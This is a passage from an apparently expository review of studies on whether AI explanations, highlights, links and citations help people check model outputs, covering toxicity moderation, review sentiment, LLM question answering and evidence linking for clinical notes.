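| None | 54.4 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| All attacks highlighted | 51.4 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Prediction, all attacks highlighted | 52.4 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Prediction, worst attack highlighted | 52.6 | 35.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Prediction, toxic keywords highlighted | 51.8 | 34.6 | 13.5 | 9.9 |

No kind of help made the workers more accurate. Showing them the prediction slowed them down, and highlighting all the attacks removed the delay. Highlights without a prediction raised the share of underestimates from 27.6% to 35.3%. Carton and colleagues suggest that workers concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked the rest. When workers could already see the prediction, adding highlights did not significantly change these errors.

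In many earlier studies, the model was much more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve just by deferring to it, but the model alone would have done even better. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations could produce complementary performance, where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. To avoid the earlier imbalance, they chose tasks on which people and the model did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people, which left about 100 for each version of each task after screening.

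In one task, participants decided whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The model classified 84% of them correctly, and people without help classified 82% correctly. When people saw the model's prediction and its confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%. When they also saw highlights on the words that LIME ranked as most influential, their accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. The results were similar for book reviews and for law school admission questions, where the explanations were short written arguments.

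On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, they helped even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to trust the model less.

Highlights may be a poor format for some of these tasks. In *BiasX* (2023), a study with over 450 participants, written explanations helped content moderators recognise subtle toxicity. A written explanation can state the offensive implication of a comment that contains no offensive words.

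### Explanations that a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general account of these results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation enables complementary performance only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a model outputs only that there is a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze, which takes a long time. If the model also draws the route, the person can quickly trace it to check whether it crosses a wall.

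Some questions about documents work the same way. If a model says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader can check this against one sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, without reading about his career.

A highlight in a film review usually can't help a reader check the model's label. In Fok and Weld's example, a model labels a review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The correct label depends on the whole review, so the reader has to read all of it anyway, and the highlight saves no work.

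To support their argument, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and all five produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, the model's recommendation and confidence also produced it without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, they classified two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts differently, apparently because one let people question the model interactively. Classifying the explanations before running the experiment would make for a stronger test.

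Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because a justification the model invented afterwards still helps if the reader can check it. That seems right for the Einstein question, but it doesn't apply to a developer who wants to know whether the model will make mistakes on other inputs. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for that purpose.

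The maze also shows the limits of a single piece of evidence. A drawn route that runs into a wall doesn't prove there is no way out. One valid route doesn't show which of three exits is closest either, because the person needs the shortest route to each. Similarly, a clause can show that a contract mentions a 30-day notice period, but it can't rule out a later clause that changes it.

### Passages, links and written explanations

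More recent experiments test whether evidence helps people check answers written by language models. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search program had matched to the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

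| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements correct (%) | Answers accepted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 41% with the explanation. People who had the paragraphs also rejected more of the correct answers, about 16% compared with 9% for people who had the full article.

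The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of written explanations. Irons and colleagues prompted the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. Participants therefore had reason to trust the explanation more than was warranted. A model that presented evidence for and against each answer might have done less harm.

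Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting material. Outside an experiment, many people never look at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from an imaginary assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, three links to web pages, or both. These are the percentages of questions that participants got right:

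| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Links | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Links helped whether Theta was right or wrong, whereas an explanation alone helped only when Theta was right. But when Theta was wrong, people who saw links but no explanation still answered more than two thirds of the questions incorrectly. The researchers chose questions that most people answer incorrectly, so the error rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

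Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so this gap may partly be due to more careful people clicking more often. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

People often accepted Theta's wrong answers even when the explanation on the screen contradicted them. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted its wrong answer, compared with 83.3% when the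 explanation was consistent with it.

*HoT* (2025) tests a method in which a language model highlights the facts in a question that its written reasoning refers to. With highlights, people checked answers faster, taking 47 seconds per answer on average. They correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, little better than guessing.

Experts can also rely too much on cited answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used written cases to test a medical assistant that retrieves and cites sources. The physicians' accuracy rose, but some accepted wrong advice. Every version of the assistant showed citations, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. The paper suggests comparing advice without citations to advice shown with evidence that supports it, contradicts it, or is only about the same topic. That comparison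 would show whether people respond to the content of the evidence or only to its presence.

### Contrary text outside the highlight

A reader who looks only at a short highlight can miss nearby text that changes its meaning. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly calls a book review positive and highlights its first sentence, which is the most positive. They point out that participants could easily stop there and miss the negative ending. In their pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting evidence for both labels reduced reliance on wrong predictions. In the main study, they highlighted both sides only when the model was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain predictions, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt the model without knowing the right answer.

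In the toxicity experiment, highlighting only the worst attack in a comment led to about the same accuracy as highlighting every attack, although Carton and colleagues had earlier argued for showing moderators all of them. This was a weak test, because the model classified about half of the comments as harmless and highlighted little or nothing in them under either method.

How much useful information a short passage leaves out probably depends on the question. According to Jarolím and colleagues, a 2023 study by Leonhardt and colleagues found that people judge short, well-chosen spans faster without losing accuracy. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, Irons and colleagues also found no significant differences in accuracy between the three kinds of evidence. For answers that were lists or summaries, people did better with the full article than with three paragraphs, but the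 difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

A sensible design would therefore highlight the span inside the full document, so that readers can keep reading past it. Researchers could measure the danger directly by placing a contradicting sentence just after the supporting one and counting how many people notice the contradiction with and without the highlight.

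### Linking a clinical note to the conversation

Doctors increasingly use language models to turn a recorded appointment into a written note, which they then have to check. The conversations in one dataset average 1,500 words, and a doctor may have to search the transcript again for every line of the note. In *Fast Evidence Extraction for Grounded Language Model Outputs*, Mani, Liang and Lipton (2024) built models that find the parts of the conversation related to a given line of the note. All three worked at Abridge, which sells software for writing such notes.

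The most accurate of the three designs reads each line of the note together with every sentence of the conversation. This is slow because the model must process the whole conversation again for each line. A faster design processes the conversation once, stores a numerical representation of each sentence, and compares each line of the note with those representations. A third design stores more detail about each sentence and adds a layer that relates its words to those in the note. All three also have a component that combines information from across the conversation, which helps when the meaning of one sentence depends on another.

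The models learned from thousands of appointments in which people had marked the evidence for each line. Precision and recall compare the models' results with these markings. The last column gives the share of 250 examples in which a person was satisfied with the evidence.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Satisfactory evidence (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word matching | 63.0 | 39.0 | 65.0 |
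| Line and conversation read separately | 75.6 | 80.3 | 90.0 |
| Separate reading with an added layer | 76.4 | 82.2 | 94.0 |
| Line and conversation read together | 81.3 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

People were often satisfied with evidence that differed from the markings, because doctors and patients may discuss the same thing more than once. But when the team dropped or reordered words in the notes, satisfaction with the third design fell from 94% to 80%.

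Mani and colleagues report that their architecture responds four times as fast as a RoBERTa baseline. On a public dataset of Wikipedia summaries, they report a 5.8-times speedup for the third design, with an F1 of 74.5 compared with 77.7 for the best earlier method.

Two clinicians tried the evidence links on about half of their notes. One estimated that checking a note took one minute instead of five and that the system found the right evidence more than 75% of the time, and also reported being more likely to check the whole note. The other estimated a saving of one to two minutes, or almost half the time. These impressions are encouraging, but Mani and colleagues acknowledge that they don't amount to a rigorous study. The clinicians estimated their own times, and nobody measured how many errors they caught. A better trial would insert known errors into notes and count how many of those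 errors doctors find with and without the links, much as Irons and colleagues did with wrong answers.

Some errors have no passage to link to. The software may write "No clubbing or cyanosis" (no swollen fingertips or bluish skin) by default in the physical examination section, even if nobody mentioned either. The doctor would have to read the whole transcript to confirm that the conversation never covered them. The links also start from the note, so they can't show what it left out. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note omits it, every line of the note can still link to a passage that supports it.
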